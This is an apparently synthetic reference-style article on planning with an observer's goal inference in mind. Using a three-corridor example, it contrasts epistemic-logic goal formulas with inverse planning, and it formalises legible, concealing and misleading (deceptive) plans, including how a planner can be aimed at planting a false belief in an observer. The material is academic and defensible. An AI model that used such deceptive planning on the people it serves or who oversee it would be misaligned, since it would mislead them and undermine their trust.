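# Encoding an observer's goal inference: nested-belief goals in epistemic planning compared with inverse planning

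## Planning for what an observer will conclude

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its observed behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on it since the 1980s, mostly from the observer's side. But an agent that knows it is being observed can plan with that inference in mind. A robot crossing a busy room, for example, may want people to recognise its goal early if they have to keep out of its way. An agent may also want to hide its goal or lead the observer to infer the wrong one.

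A designer can give a planner this aim in two ways. In epistemic planning, the designer writes a logical formula about what the observer should believe at the end, and the planner searches for actions that make the formula true. In inverse planning, the planner simulates an observer who infers goals by Bayes' rule, and its reward depends on the probabilities this observer assigns to the possible goals.

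### Actor, observer and candidate goals

An actor, *a*, plans and acts while an observer, *o*, watches and tries to work out which of a set of candidate goals the actor is pursuing. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) defines this problem precisely for movement on a map. The problem has five parts: the map, with a travel cost on every edge; a set G of possible destinations; a start location; a sequence O of observed locations; and a prior probability for each destination, assumed to be equal. A solution is a probability Pr(g | O) for every g in G, and it is good if the real destination is at least as probable as any other. The paper's motivating example is a convoy that escorts a VIP to one of five destinations while an enemy waits to send an assassin to the right one.

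Older recognition systems inferred goals by matching observed movements against a library of known plans. More recent ones replace the library with the assumption that a rational agent takes an optimal or near-optimal path to its goal, so a goal becomes less plausible the further the observed behaviour departs from such a path. An actor with the same model can calculate in advance how plausible each path would make its possible goals, and choose its path accordingly. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes this inversion of goal recognition as the common way to think about deceptive planning.

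The observer in this literature is usually naive. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) notes that the earlier deceptive path-planning methods it reviews all assume a passive observer, one who cannot interfere with the actor's surroundings. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) still models the adversary as a passive observer who expects agents to follow an optimal path. Such an observer in effect makes the keyhole assumption, that the actor behaves as if nobody were watching. An observer who suspected the actor of trying to influence their conclusions would interpret the same movements differently.

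### Three corridors

The following example was constructed for this reference and comes from no published study. From a start point, the actor enters one of three one-way corridors: west, middle or east. The observer sees only which corridor the actor enters. The candidate goals are destinations A and B, and the actor's true goal is A. A single route leads from each corridor to each destination. The total cost of each trip, counted from the start point, is as follows.

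| Corridor | Total cost to A | Total cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| West | 4 | 6 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 |
| East | 6 | 4 |

The observer knows the layout and the costs and begins with no reason to favour either destination.

The west corridor makes more sense for an actor going to A than for one going to B, so an actor that enters it reveals its goal. This is a **legible plan**, one that lets the observer recognise the true goal. The middle corridor suits both destinations equally well, so entering it is a **concealing plan**, one that leaves the observer unable to tell the true goal from the others. The east corridor makes more sense for an actor going to B, so an actor bound for A that enters it is following a **misleading plan**, one that makes the observer believe in a false goal. *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015) draws the same three-way distinction in robotics, between clearly communicating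 true information, communicating false information, and hiding information altogether.

The shortest route to A is the middle corridor, with a length of 3. Disclosing the goal adds one unit to the route and misleading the observer adds three, while concealing the goal adds none. An actor with no interest in its audience would therefore take the middle corridor and conceal its goal by accident. Masters and Sardina note that a path can deceive without being suboptimal, since it may be an optimal path to several goals at once. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* misses this case because it characterises deceptive paths by their deviation from an optimal path.

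What an observer can infer from the actor's choice of corridor also depends on how efficient the observer expects the actor to be. If the observer is certain that the actor always takes the shortest route, only the middle corridor fits either goal, and the observer could not explain a turn west. An observer who only checks whether a goal is still reachable learns nothing from any choice, because every corridor leads to both destinations. The readings given above assume an observer between these two, who allows for detours but finds a detour of one unit more believable than a detour of three. Only this kind of observer can learn about the goal from a turn west or east.

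### Hiding the real and showing the false

Masters and Sardina follow Bell and Whaley in dividing deception into dissimulation ("hiding the real") and simulation ("showing the false"). They define both by the probabilities the observer assigns to the candidate goals. A step along a path is truthful if the real goal is strictly more probable than every other candidate. It dissimulates if some other goal is at least as probable as the real one, and simulates if some other goal is strictly more probable, so every case of simulation is also a case of dissimulation. In the example, west is truthful, the middle corridor only dissimulates, and east both dissimulates and simulates. Masters and Sardina measure the strength of simulation by how much more probable the leading false goal is than the real one. For dissimulation, they use a measure based on Shannon entropy, which captures how evenly the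 probability is spread over the candidates.

Papers differ in how they use "simulation" and "dissimulation", so it helps to check each paper's definitions. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) credits the distinction to Masters and Sardina but swaps the meanings, using "simulation" for hiding and "dissimulation" for showing the false. The terms "concealing" and "misleading" avoid this confusion.

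Deception along a fully observed path can only be temporary, because the observer eventually sees the actor stop at its real goal. Masters and Sardina therefore look for the last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful, and measure how much of the necessary journey the actor has completed by then. They subtract the optimal cost of the remaining trip from that of the whole trip, so circling a false destination adds nothing to the measure. In the corridor example, the observer loses sight of the actor at the entrance and keeps whatever conclusion it has reached by then, so the deception can last.

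### Which goal, which plan, and was it expected?

Legibility is easy to confuse with two related concepts. Chakraborti and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because the field was using "legible", "predictable", "explicable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. They separate the terms by what the observer is unsure about.

*Legibility* is how well a plan reveals the actor's goal. The observer holds a set of candidate goals, and a legible plan narrows that set as much as possible. In the surveyed papers, "transparency" means the same thing.

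*Predictability* concerns which plan the actor is following once the observer takes the goal as known. A predictable opening leaves few ways to finish.

*Explicability* also assumes the goal is known, and measures how close the plan is to what the observer expected. In the strict version, the behaviour must have at least one completion that is a solution in the observer's model of the task. If the observer expects optimal plans, an explicable plan must be optimal in the observer's model, even if it is not optimal in the actor's.

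Small gridworlds in the paper show that a plan can be explicable or predictable without being both. In one, a robot with a protruding arm avoids a straight route because the arm might hit the wall. The observer's model leaves out this constraint, so the detour is inexplicable, but it is still predictable because only one way of finishing remains after the first move. In another grid, two equally short routes begin with the same moves. Both are explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the actor will take until after the second step.

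The corridors also show how explicability, predictability and legibility differ. An observer who already knew that the goal was A would expect the actor to take the middle corridor, which makes it explicable, and only one route would remain after it, which makes it predictable. It is also the least legible of the three. The west corridor is legible, but it is not the most efficient route to A, so it is somewhat less explicable. An actor that wants observers to recognise its goal therefore sometimes has to behave slightly oddly.

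The adversarial versions reverse the objective. A legible plan minimises the number of candidate goals that remain possible, while goal obfuscation maximises it. Plan obfuscation likewise reverses the objective of predictability. A plan can achieve either kind of obfuscation without the other. The number of possible goals can also serve as a threshold. A "j-legible" plan is consistent with at most j goals, and a "k-ambiguous" plan with at least k.

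Chakraborti and colleagues add a stricter requirement, called security, that the planning algorithm produce the same observations whichever candidate goal it starts from. Otherwise an adversary who has the algorithm can rerun it with each goal and see which one yields the observed behaviour. For example, an actor might always mislead by going east when its goal is A and west when its goal is B, but an observer who knows this habit will infer A when it goes east. If the actor takes the middle corridor for both goals, even that observer cannot tell from its route which goal it has.

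### Belief and knowledge as possible worlds

A planner needs a definition of belief before it can use claims about what the observer believes. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, defines belief using possible worlds, which are alternative ways things might be. In each world, an agent considers certain worlds possible, and it believes a statement if the statement is true in all of those worlds.

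Two worlds are enough for the corridor example. The actual world is labelled gA, a goal atom, which is a proposition that is true exactly where the actor's goal is A. The other world is labelled gB. Arrows show which worlds each agent considers possible. Before the actor moves, arrows marked *o* run from each world to both worlds, because the observer cannot tell them apart. Arrows marked *a* run only from each world to itself, because the actor knows its own goal.

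K*o* means "the observer knows that" and B*o* means "the observer believes that"; K*a* and B*a* mean the same for the actor. In the left box, K*a* gA is true because the only *a*-arrow from there leads to a box where gA is true. K*o* gA is false because one *o*-arrow leads to the right box, where gA is false. The actor knows its own goal in both boxes, so the observer knows that the actor knows its goal, but not which goal that is.

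Knowledge and belief differ in the arrows they permit. What an agent knows is true by definition, so the actual world must always be among the worlds the agent considers possible. Every box needs a loop. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, requires in addition that the arrows be symmetric and transitive, and together these conditions sort the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. The usual logic of belief, KD45, gives up the loops and keeps three weaker conditions:

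- Beliefs are consistent: at least one arrow leaves every world.
- An agent that believes something believes that it believes it.
- An agent that does not believe something believes that it does not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Hintikka, who founded the possible-worlds treatment, and the standard textbook by Fagin and colleagues both say the defining difference between knowledge and belief is that only knowledge has to be true. The other conditions are more disputable. Hintikka rejected the last of them for knowledge, and Williamson has argued against the general claim that people who know something know that they know it.

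The truth requirement is the one that matters for planning. Suppose the actor goes east and successfully deceives the observer. The observer now considers only the right box possible, so the left box's only *o*-arrow goes to the right box, and the right box keeps its loop. This picture satisfies all three conditions on belief, and B*o* gB is true in the actual world although the goal is A. S5 rules this picture out because the left box would have to keep its *o*-loop, so the observer could never rule out the truth. A planner restricted to S5 can therefore represent disclosure and concealment, but representing a misleading plan requires something like KD45.

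To check a nested formula such as B*o* B*a* p, "o believes that a believes p", we start in the actual world, follow every *o*-arrow, then follow every *a*-arrow from each world reached, and check that p holds in all the resulting worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls these "iterated considered possibilities". For the deceived observer, the *o*-arrow leads from the left box to the right box, the *a*-loop stays there, and gB holds, so the observer believes that the actor believes its goal to be B. If we swap the operators, the *a*-loop stays in the left box, the *o*-arrow leads to the right box, and gB holds again. B*a* B*o* gB is therefore also true, which means the actor believes that the deception has worked.

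Nesting can require more worlds than there are distinct combinations of facts. The *Epistemic Logic* entry gives a three-world case in which two agents, *a* and *b*, both know p, but *b* does not know that *a* knows it. The first two worlds have the same facts, with p true in both, but *a* knows p only in the first. In the second, *a* cannot rule out the third world, where p is false. Agent *b* cannot tell the first world from the second. If we deleted the first world and made the second the actual one, *a* would no longer know p.

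A formula's modal depth is the number of belief operators nested inside one another, so B*o* B*a* p has depth two. A **second-order belief goal** is a goal that the observer hold, or lack, a belief about the actor's mental state. The goal B*o* gA is second-order even though its depth is one, because the atom gA describes something in the actor's mind without a second operator.

### A formula to satisfy or a reward to maximise

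The two formalisms differ in what counts as success. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) defines an epistemic planning task as a starting model of what each agent considers possible, a set of actions and a goal formula. A plan solves the task if the formula is true at the end. In Bolander's running example, a father must get a birthday present home and wrapped, and the goal can also require that his daughter does not know he has it. The actions come from dynamic epistemic logic, where an event model describes how an action changes what each agent considers possible. In the corridor example, the goal might be B*o* gA. If entering west makes that formula true, west is a solution, regardless of its extra unit of cost or the strength of the observer's conviction. Inverse planning represents the observer's state as a probability for each candidate goal and updates it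 with a softmax likelihood, which makes costlier behaviour less probable without ruling it out. The actor then maximises a reward that depends on those probabilities. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), for example, uses different reward functions for legibility and explicability and plots how the observer's belief changes as the agent moves. Such an actor can weigh a somewhat better chance of recognition against one more unit of travel, and it will take the middle corridor if recognition is worth little to it.

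## Goal inference as a model update in dynamic epistemic logic

A formula such as B*o* gA can become true only if some action changes which worlds the observer considers possible. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) describes such changes. Its central operation, the product update, goes back to a 1998 paper by Baltag, Moss and Solecki, who gave actions the same form as states of information, a set of alternatives with arrows to the ones each agent considers possible. Bolander and Andersen used these actions as the steps of a plan in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (2011).

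### Event models and product update

In symbols, an epistemic planning task has an initial epistemic model s₀, a finite set of event models as its actions and a goal formula φ. A plan α₁, …, αₙ solves it if every action is applicable when its turn comes and

s₀ ⊗ α₁ ⊗ … ⊗ αₙ ⊨ φ

where ⊗ is the product update and ⊨ means that the formula on the right is true in the model on the left. Bolander (2023), in *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots*, the slides of a conference talk, defines the task in these terms.

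An event model describes what may be going on when somebody acts. It contains:

- a finite set of events, one of which is the event that actually occurs;
- a relation Q*i* for each agent *i*, drawn as arrows, where an arrow from e to f means that when e occurs, *i* considers it possible that f is occurring;
- a precondition pre(e) for each event, which is a formula that must be true in a world for e to occur there;
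- a postcondition post(e) for each event, which lists the atoms that e makes true or false.

Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021) point out in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* that the classic 1998 framework was later extended with postconditions and with the option of marking several worlds or events as candidates for the actual one. A planner needs this option if it is itself unsure of the facts. The actor in the corridor example knows its own goal, so one actual world is enough.

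The product update combines an epistemic model M, with worlds W and relations R*i*, and an event model. Three rules define the new model:

- **Worlds.** W′ = {(w, e) : M, w ⊨ pre(e)}. Every new world pairs an old world with an event that can occur in it.
- **Arrows.** (w, e) R′*i* (v, f) if and only if w R*i* v and e Q*i* f. Agent *i* considers a pair possible if it considered the old world possible and also considers the event possible.
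- **Facts.** An atom is true at (w, e) if post(e) makes it true, or if it was true at w and post(e) does not make it false.

The new actual world pairs the old actual world with the event that occurs. If that event's precondition is false in the actual world, the pair does not exist and the action is not applicable.

Bolander and Andersen illustrate the update with the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether children can reason about other people's beliefs. A marble is in a basket, and everyone knows it. Sally leaves the room, and a child watches Anne move the marble to a box. The event model has two events, one in which Anne leaves the marble alone and one in which she moves it. Both have the precondition that the marble is in the basket. Anne and the child can tell the events apart, but Sally can't. Applying the two events to the one initial world gives two new worlds,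 and Sally considers both possible. The child now knows that Sally doesn't know where the marble is.

In this version Sally is uncertain, whereas in the original test she is mistaken. This is because Bolander and Andersen model knowledge and require S5 relations throughout, although they remark that most of their framework would also work for belief. To give Sally a false belief, we can let her arrow from "Anne moves the marble" lead only to "Anne leaves it alone", and put a loop on the latter. After the update, Sally's only arrow leads to a world where the marble is still in the basket. *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) represents agents who miss an action in this way, with a one-way arrow from what happened to an event in which nothing happens.

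### Who sees what, but not why

The arrows and preconditions in these examples represent who sees what, but not why an agent acts. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann describe a robot and a human looking for a pair of glasses that is in one of two boxes. The human sees the robot look into the first box but does not see what is inside. In the event model for this action, the robot can tell the event "the glasses are in there" from the event "they are not", but the human cannot. After the update, the human knows that the robot knows where the glasses are. The human cannot conclude from this model that the robot looked because it wants to find them, since the notation for an action includes the agent who performs it but not that agent's purpose.

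Buckingham and colleagues model observation in much finer detail. Their action language, mA∗, has statements of the form "*i* observes this action if φ" and sorts agents into full observers, partial observers and oblivious ones. They wanted it to handle a harder version of the Sally-Anne story, in which Sally leaves the room but secretly watches Anne move the marble. Anne should then believe, wrongly, that Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket. The original semantics of mA∗ gives the wrong result because its event model uses only the observers in the actual world. Buckingham and colleagues instead create separate events for the different combinations of observers found across the worlds, and write each combination into the precondition of its event. The event that an agent takes to be occurring can therefore already depend on a hidden fact about another agent, namely whether that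 agent is watching. Goal inference needs it to depend in the same way on what another agent wants.

In the corridor example, an ordinary event model for the move west has a single event. Its precondition is that the actor is at the start, and its postcondition puts the actor in the west corridor. Both the gA-world and the gB-world satisfy the precondition, so the observer still considers both possible after the update. The same holds for the other two corridors, so the observer learns nothing about the goal despite seeing the whole movement.

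### An event that occurs and an event the observer presumes

For goal inference, the worlds in this model must also contain goal atoms, as they already do in the initial model of the corridor example, and the preconditions must specify which goals an action fits.

The event that occurs needs a weaker precondition than the event the observer takes to be occurring. If a single event had the fitting goals in its precondition, misleading behaviour would be physically impossible in the model, and the planner would never find a misleading plan. For example, if the move east required gB, an actor whose goal is A could not make it, because gB is false in the actual world.

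Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, solved the corresponding problem for lies. When agent *a* tells agent *b* that φ, the event model has three events with different preconditions. A truthful speaker believes φ, a lying speaker believes φ is false, and a bluffing speaker believes neither. The speaker knows which event is occurring. But *b*'s arrows lead from all three events to the truthful one, so *b* takes a liar for an honest speaker and comes to believe φ. Van Ditmarsch counts the intention to deceive as part of lying but leaves it out of the model, whose preconditions refer only to the speaker's beliefs.

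The corridor model used from here on applies the same idea to goals and was constructed for this reference. Each of the three moves has two events:

- The *actual event* e has only the physical precondition that the actor is at the start.
- The *presumed event* f has the same physical precondition and also requires that the actor have a goal that fits the move.

Both events have the same physical effect. The actor can tell them apart, so its only arrows are loops on e and f. The observer has an arrow from e to f and a loop on f.

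The event models, product update, one-way arrow to a presumed event, and preconditions about the acting agent's mind come from published work. The constructed example adds goal atoms to those preconditions, a cost test for whether a goal fits, and the results below.

A goal fits a move if reaching it through that corridor costs at most one unit more than the cheapest route to it. The cheapest route costs 3 for both destinations, so a goal fits if the total cost is at most 4. The event model contains no costs, so the modeller works out which goals fit from the cost table beforehand and writes the result into the precondition. Buckingham and colleagues complain that many papers on epistemic planning present event models without explaining how to construct them. In the corridor example, a cost table and a threshold are enough to generate all six events. A journey of several steps would take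 more work, because whether each step fits depends on the cost so far, and the model would need extra atoms to track that cost.

### The three updates

The updates start from the two-world model introduced earlier, in which the actor can tell gA from gB and the observer cannot. The table shows how each move updates this model.

| Move | Fitting goals | Worlds the observer considers possible afterwards | Result |
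|---|---|---|---|
| West | A (cost 4) | (gA, f) | B*o* gA |
| Middle | A (cost 3), B (cost 3) | (gA, f) and (gB, f) | neither B*o* gA nor B*o* gB |
| East | B (cost 4) | (gB, f) | B*o* gB, although gA is true |

For the move east, two worlds and two events give four possible pairs. The actual event, e, can occur in either world, so (gA, e) and (gB, e) both survive. The presumed event, f, requires gB, so (gB, f) survives and (gA, f) does not. The actor's goal is A and e occurs, so the actual world is (gA, e). The observer's arrows from there lead to the pairs it considers possible. It considered both gA and gB possible beforehand and takes e for f, so the candidates are (gA, f) and (gB, f). Only (gB, f) survived, so the observer believes that the goal is B.

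The actor's loop on (gA, e) remains, so the actor still believes that its goal is A. At (gB, f) both agents have only loops, so the observer also believes that gB is common belief, meaning that both agents believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on. Van Ditmarsch finds the same result after a successful lie. His diagram has the same shape, with a single arrow from the actual world, where the statement is false, to a world where it is true and both agents agree on it.

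After the move west, the observer's only arrow from (gA, e) leads to (gA, f). These two worlds have the same facts, and their arrows lead to matching worlds, so they satisfy the same formulas and a planner can merge them. The world (gB, e) no longer matters because it can't be reached from the actual world. This leaves one gA-world with a loop for each agent, so the agents now have a correct common belief about the actor's goal.

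All four pairs survive the move through the middle corridor. The observer's arrows from the actual world lead to a gA-world and a gB-world, as they did before the actor moved. After merging, only the actor's location has changed.

All three results come from the same event structure, and the preconditions differ only in which goals fit. A planner can therefore use one set of actions whether its goal formula specifies disclosure, concealment or deception.

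The observer's arrow from e to f encodes the keyhole assumption, under which the observer presumes that any move serves a fitting goal and never considers that the actor may have chosen it for its effect on an audience. Deception and disclosure both depend on this assumption. Suppose we drop it by giving the observer arrows in both directions between e and f, and loops on both. After the move east, the observer would consider (gA, e) possible as well as (gB, f), so the deception would fail. After the move west, it would consider (gB, e) possible as well as (gA, f), so an actor that wanted to disclose its goal would also fail.

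### When no goal fits

The results also depend on the threshold of one extra unit, but any threshold of at least one and less than three gives the same three updates. At three, every corridor fits both goals because even the longest trips take only 6 units, so the observer learns nothing from any move.

At zero, the observer expects strictly optimal behaviour. Taking the west corridor is not optimal for either goal, so f, the presumed event for the move west, cannot occur in any world. The update leaves only (gA, e) and (gB, e), and the observer has no arrows left because each would have to lead to a pair containing f.

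An agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible, so an agent that considers no world possible believes every formula. The observer now believes gA, gB, their negations and every contradiction. As van Ditmarsch stresses, the logic itself remains consistent, and only this agent's beliefs are inconsistent. But with a threshold of zero, the move west makes both B*o* gA and B*o* gB true, so it would count both as a plan for disclosing the goal and as a plan for deceiving the observer. A designer can exclude such plans by adding ¬B*o* ⊥ to the goal formula, which requires that the observer not believe a contradiction, but this doesn't specify what a surprised observer would believe.

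An observer can also lose all its worlds in another way. Suppose the threshold is again one and the actor has gone east, so the observer believes gB. A camera at destination A then shows the observer that the actor has arrived there. This new information requires gA, but the only world the observer considers possible is a gB-world, so the update removes it and again no arrows remain. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, describe this as a general problem. When an agent with a false belief senses the truth, the product update yields a model that no longer satisfies KD45, the usual conditions on belief. They add that most DEL-based approaches do not provide for belief revision.

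The observer with the camera could recover from its surprise by giving up its belief in gB, because gA explains everything it has seen. The observer who expects strictly optimal behaviour and sees a turn west cannot recover by switching goals, since neither goal explains the turn, so it has to give up an assumption about how the actor behaves.

### Repairing the observer's beliefs

Research on belief change distinguishes update from revision. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) defines an update as a response to actions that change the world, and a revision as a correction of beliefs about a world that has stayed the same. When an actor turns into a corridor, the observer updates its belief about the actor's location and revises its belief about the actor's goal, which was the same all along.

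Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of addressee by how they react to a statement that contradicts their beliefs. A credulous addressee accepts it and ends up with inconsistent beliefs. A sceptical addressee ignores it and keeps its beliefs. A revising addressee accepts it and gives up the beliefs that conflict with it. His main example is a riddle in which Anne and Bill each receive a number, and both know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. If Anne begins by claiming to know Bill's number, her claim contradicts Bill's beliefs, because he thinks she has 2 or 4 and she could not know his number in either case. If he is credulous, he accepts the claim and no longer considers any world possible.

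A sceptical observer in the corridor example would avoid the collapse in both cases. We can model one by adding a third event, which applies when the observer already believes that no fitting goal is present and leaves its beliefs unchanged. Under strict optimality, this observer sees the turn west, finds no explanation and still considers both goals possible. Its beliefs stay consistent, but it now learns no more from a turn west than from a turn into the middle corridor. With the camera at destination A, the same policy has the absurd result that the observer watches the actor arrive at A and still believes that the actor's goal was B.

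Engesser and colleagues name plausibility orderings as the usual way to model revision. Each agent ranks the worlds by plausibility and believes what is true in the most plausible ones. In the corridor example, the move east would rank the gA-world below the gB-world without removing it. When the camera showed the actor at A, the observer would switch to the gA-world. Ranking the worlds is not enough to handle the turn west under strict optimality, because the presumed event cannot occur in any of them. The model would also need a less plausible alternative event, such as a move west by an actor that tolerates a detour of one unit.

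Engesser and colleagues do not use rankings. In their formalism, a state lists, for each agent and each fact, whether the agent has a true belief about the fact and whether it has a "mere belief" about it, meaning one that falls short of knowledge. A true belief that is not a mere belief counts as observation of the fact. When an agent with a false belief starts to observe the fact, the action changes both entries, so the agent goes directly from false belief to knowledge.

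With gA as the fact, this method could handle the camera. The deceived observer has a false belief about gA, and we can treat the arrival at A as the moment it begins to observe the truth. But the method cannot produce the false belief, because Engesser and colleagues assume that agents never acquire a new belief without observation. The observer sees only a turn, and the formalism has no step for inferring a goal from it. Another limitation is that an agent that can see that another is not observing a fact automatically knows whether the other's belief about it is true, false or absent. An actor that knows the observer is unable to check its goal therefore could not be unsure what the observer has concluded.

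Buckingham and colleagues do not deal with revision. They are unsure whether their semantics preserves KD45, and they refer to other extensions of mA∗ for correcting false beliefs. Their event models are more elaborate than the ones above, but they use the ordinary product update, so an observer whose only remaining possible world fails a precondition would still be left with no possible worlds.

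*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) states that there is no established theory of how to change an epistemic model when a belief in it turns out to be false. Part of the difficulty is that planners keep all agents' beliefs in a single model so they can update it action by action, and repairing one agent's beliefs can then damage another's.

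Thielscher and Son adapt the standard requirements for rational revision, the AGM postulates of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, to such models. One of their consistency postulates requires that an agent who comes to believe something logically possible end up with consistent beliefs. Another requires that no other agent lose its consistency. The observer with the camera has to accept gA, which is logically possible, so the first postulate requires its beliefs to be consistent afterwards. Under strict optimality, the turn west would require the observer to accept a contradiction, that a goal fits when none does, so the first postulate does not require consistent beliefs in that case.

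Thielscher and Son also show that the generalised AGM postulates guarantee little. Their simplest operator, full-meet revision, satisfies all of them. But if the new belief contradicts the old ones, the operator replaces the model with one in which agents believe only logical truths, and then adds the new belief. In the camera example, the observer would correctly believe that the goal is A, but the actor would no longer know its own goal. Thielscher and Son consider this operator too drastic for practical use and propose another based on event models. If the agent still considers the new information possible, the second operator discards the worlds where the information is false. If the agent has ruled the information out, the operator changes the facts in the worlds the agent considers possible until the information is true there. The observer's gB-world would become a gA-world.

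None of these methods specifies how the strict observer should interpret a turn west. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023) comes closer. It formalises how agents can recover when a false initial assumption has made their beliefs inconsistent. Strict optimality is an assumption of this kind. An observer that replaced it with a tolerance of one unit could reconsider the turn west and conclude that the goal is A.

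### Goal atoms and goal operators

In all these models, gA is an atom, just as "the marble is in the basket" is. Nothing in the logic connects it with destination A, or with wanting anything. Only the preconditions, which the modeller derived from the cost table, make that connection. If we reinterpreted gA as "the actor is left-handed" and kept the same preconditions, the three updates would be the same.

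The alternative is an operator G*a* φ, "*a* has the goal that φ", with its own arrows from each world to the worlds in which the actor's goals are fulfilled. The operator could apply to any formula, including one about beliefs. For example, G*a* B*o* gB would mean that the actor wants the observer to believe that its goal is B. With atoms, the modeller would have to add a new one for every aim of this kind. An operator also allows general principles, such as that agents know their own goals. In the corridor model, the actor knows its own goal only because its arrows in the initial model happen to be loops.

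But a goal operator complicates the logic, because the modeler has to decide which principles govern it and how its arrows change when an event occurs. If it works like the belief operator, an agent that has a goal also has every logical consequence of that goal as a goal, which is hard to accept. Atoms avoid these questions, and existing methods apply to them unchanged. For instance, the revision operators of Thielscher and Son work only with new beliefs about propositional facts, so they can handle B*o* gA but not a belief about a formula that contains a goal operator.

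Van Ditmarsch mentions earlier work in both directions. One logic of lying and bluffing includes intentions, but it does not treat a lie as an action that changes the model. Another adds "agent types" to the language, so that formulas can refer to truthful, lying and bluffing agents. A goal atom works much like an agent type, as a fixed label for the kind of actor the observer may be facing.

Bolander's 2023 slides list open questions in epistemic planning, including how to extend it to mental states other than belief, knowledge and observation, such as attention and goals or intentions. Another open question concerns implicit coordination, in which agents carry out a joint plan without agreeing on it first. Bolander suggests adding forward induction, which interprets an agent's earlier moves as purposeful, so that agents could recognise each other's goals. Attention has received more work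 since then, including *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (2025). *Beyond the Spell* (2024) adapts a logic of attentive and inattentive agents to deliberate misdirection, and represents the deceiver's words and gestures as event models. That kind of misdirection manipulates what the audience notices, whereas the actor in the corridor example relies on what an observer infers after seeing the whole move.

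## Revealing, concealing and misleading as belief goals over the same actions

The moves in the corridor model can leave the observer believing gA, believing gB or unsure between them. A designer can make a planner aim for one of these results by adding a condition on the observer's beliefs to the actor's ordinary task. Let atA be true when the actor has reached destination A. The observer keeps the belief it formed at the entrance. Every corridor leads to A, so the task atA alone permits all three plans, and the belief condition selects among them.

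### The goal formulas and their cheapest plans

The formula ¬B*o* ¬gA means that the observer does not believe gA to be false, or in other words considers gA possible.

| Aim | Goal formula | Plans that satisfy it | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | atA | west, middle, east | middle, cost 3 |
| Legible | atA ∧ B*o* gA | west | west, cost 4 |
| Concealing, weak form | atA ∧ ¬B*o* gA | middle, east | middle, cost 3 |
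| Concealing, strong form | atA ∧ ¬B*o* ¬gA ∧ ¬B*o* ¬gB | middle | middle, cost 3 |
| Misleading | atA ∧ B*o* gB | east | east, cost 6 |

The actor's goal is A throughout, so gA is true in the actual world and B*o* gB describes a false belief. The formulas don't include costs, so any plan in the third column solves its task. A planner that also minimises cost returns the plan in the fourth column.

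The two concealing formulas have the same optimal plan here, but they are not equivalent. An observer who believes gB does not believe gA, so a misled observer satisfies the weak formula. If the middle corridor were closed, a planner given the weak formula would send the actor east for 6 units and give the observer a false belief, although the designer may only have wanted privacy. Given the strong formula, the planner would report that no plan exists.

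With more than two candidates, the strong form generalises to "the observer considers at least k goals possible". The formula is a disjunction over all sets of k candidate goals, and each disjunct requires the observer to consider every goal in its set possible. An observer can satisfy this formula and still be misled. If the true goal is A, for example, an observer who has ruled out A but hesitates between B and C considers two goals possible. The designer therefore has to add ¬B*o* ¬gA, which keeps A among the goals the observer considers possible. A relaxed form of legibility, "at most j goals possible", is the negation of "at least j + 1".

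Only the legible and the misleading formula need the extra clause ¬B*o* ⊥, because an observer with inconsistent beliefs already fails both concealing ones.

### Why the actions can stay the same

The initial model and the event models determine which models a planner can reach. The event models and the product update do not depend on the planner's goal. The planner uses the goal formula only to test the models it reaches. Replacing B*o* gA with B*o* gB therefore changes the test but not which models are reachable.

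Whether a move is legible or misleading depends on the actor's goal. For an actor whose goal is B, going east is the legible plan, at a cost of 4. For an actor whose goal is A, the same move is misleading and costs 6. Before the move, the observer's arrows from the gA-world and the gB-world lead to the same worlds, and its arrow from the actual event leads to the presumed event in either case. After the move, its arrows from (gA, e) and (gB, e) also lead to the same worlds, so its conclusion cannot depend on the actor's real goal. Any corridor that lets a B-bound actor disclose its goal therefore also lets an A-bound actor fake that goal. Removing the means of deception from the action set would also remove means of disclosure, so a ban on deception has to go into the goal, for example as atA ∧ ¬B*o* gB.

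Deception can also enter a plan whose goal formula does not mention it. In another version of van Ditmarsch's riddle of the consecutive numbers, Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number, and Bill lies that he knows hers. Anne believes him, wrongly concludes that he has 1, and says that she now knows his number. From this, Bill learns that she has 2, because with 4 she could not have believed him. If Bill had truthfully said that he did not know her number, Anne would have worked out that he has 3 and made the same statement, and he would still have learned her number. A planner whose only goal is for Bill to know Anne's number therefore has no reason to prefer the honest answer.

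### One search algorithm for disclosure and concealment

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) presents a planner that handles legibility and concealment in this way. The observer knows the actor's starting state, possible actions and candidate goals, but its sensors do not distinguish all actions. In the paper's opening example, a port has to load a sensitive crate onto a ship and take in new cargo. The observer's sensors register a loading or a delivery without identifying the crates. The observer can work out from the known inventory which crate went aboard if the port loads it before taking in the new cargo, but not if the new cargo comes in first. The two plans have the same cost and the same effects at the port, and differ only in the order of their actions.

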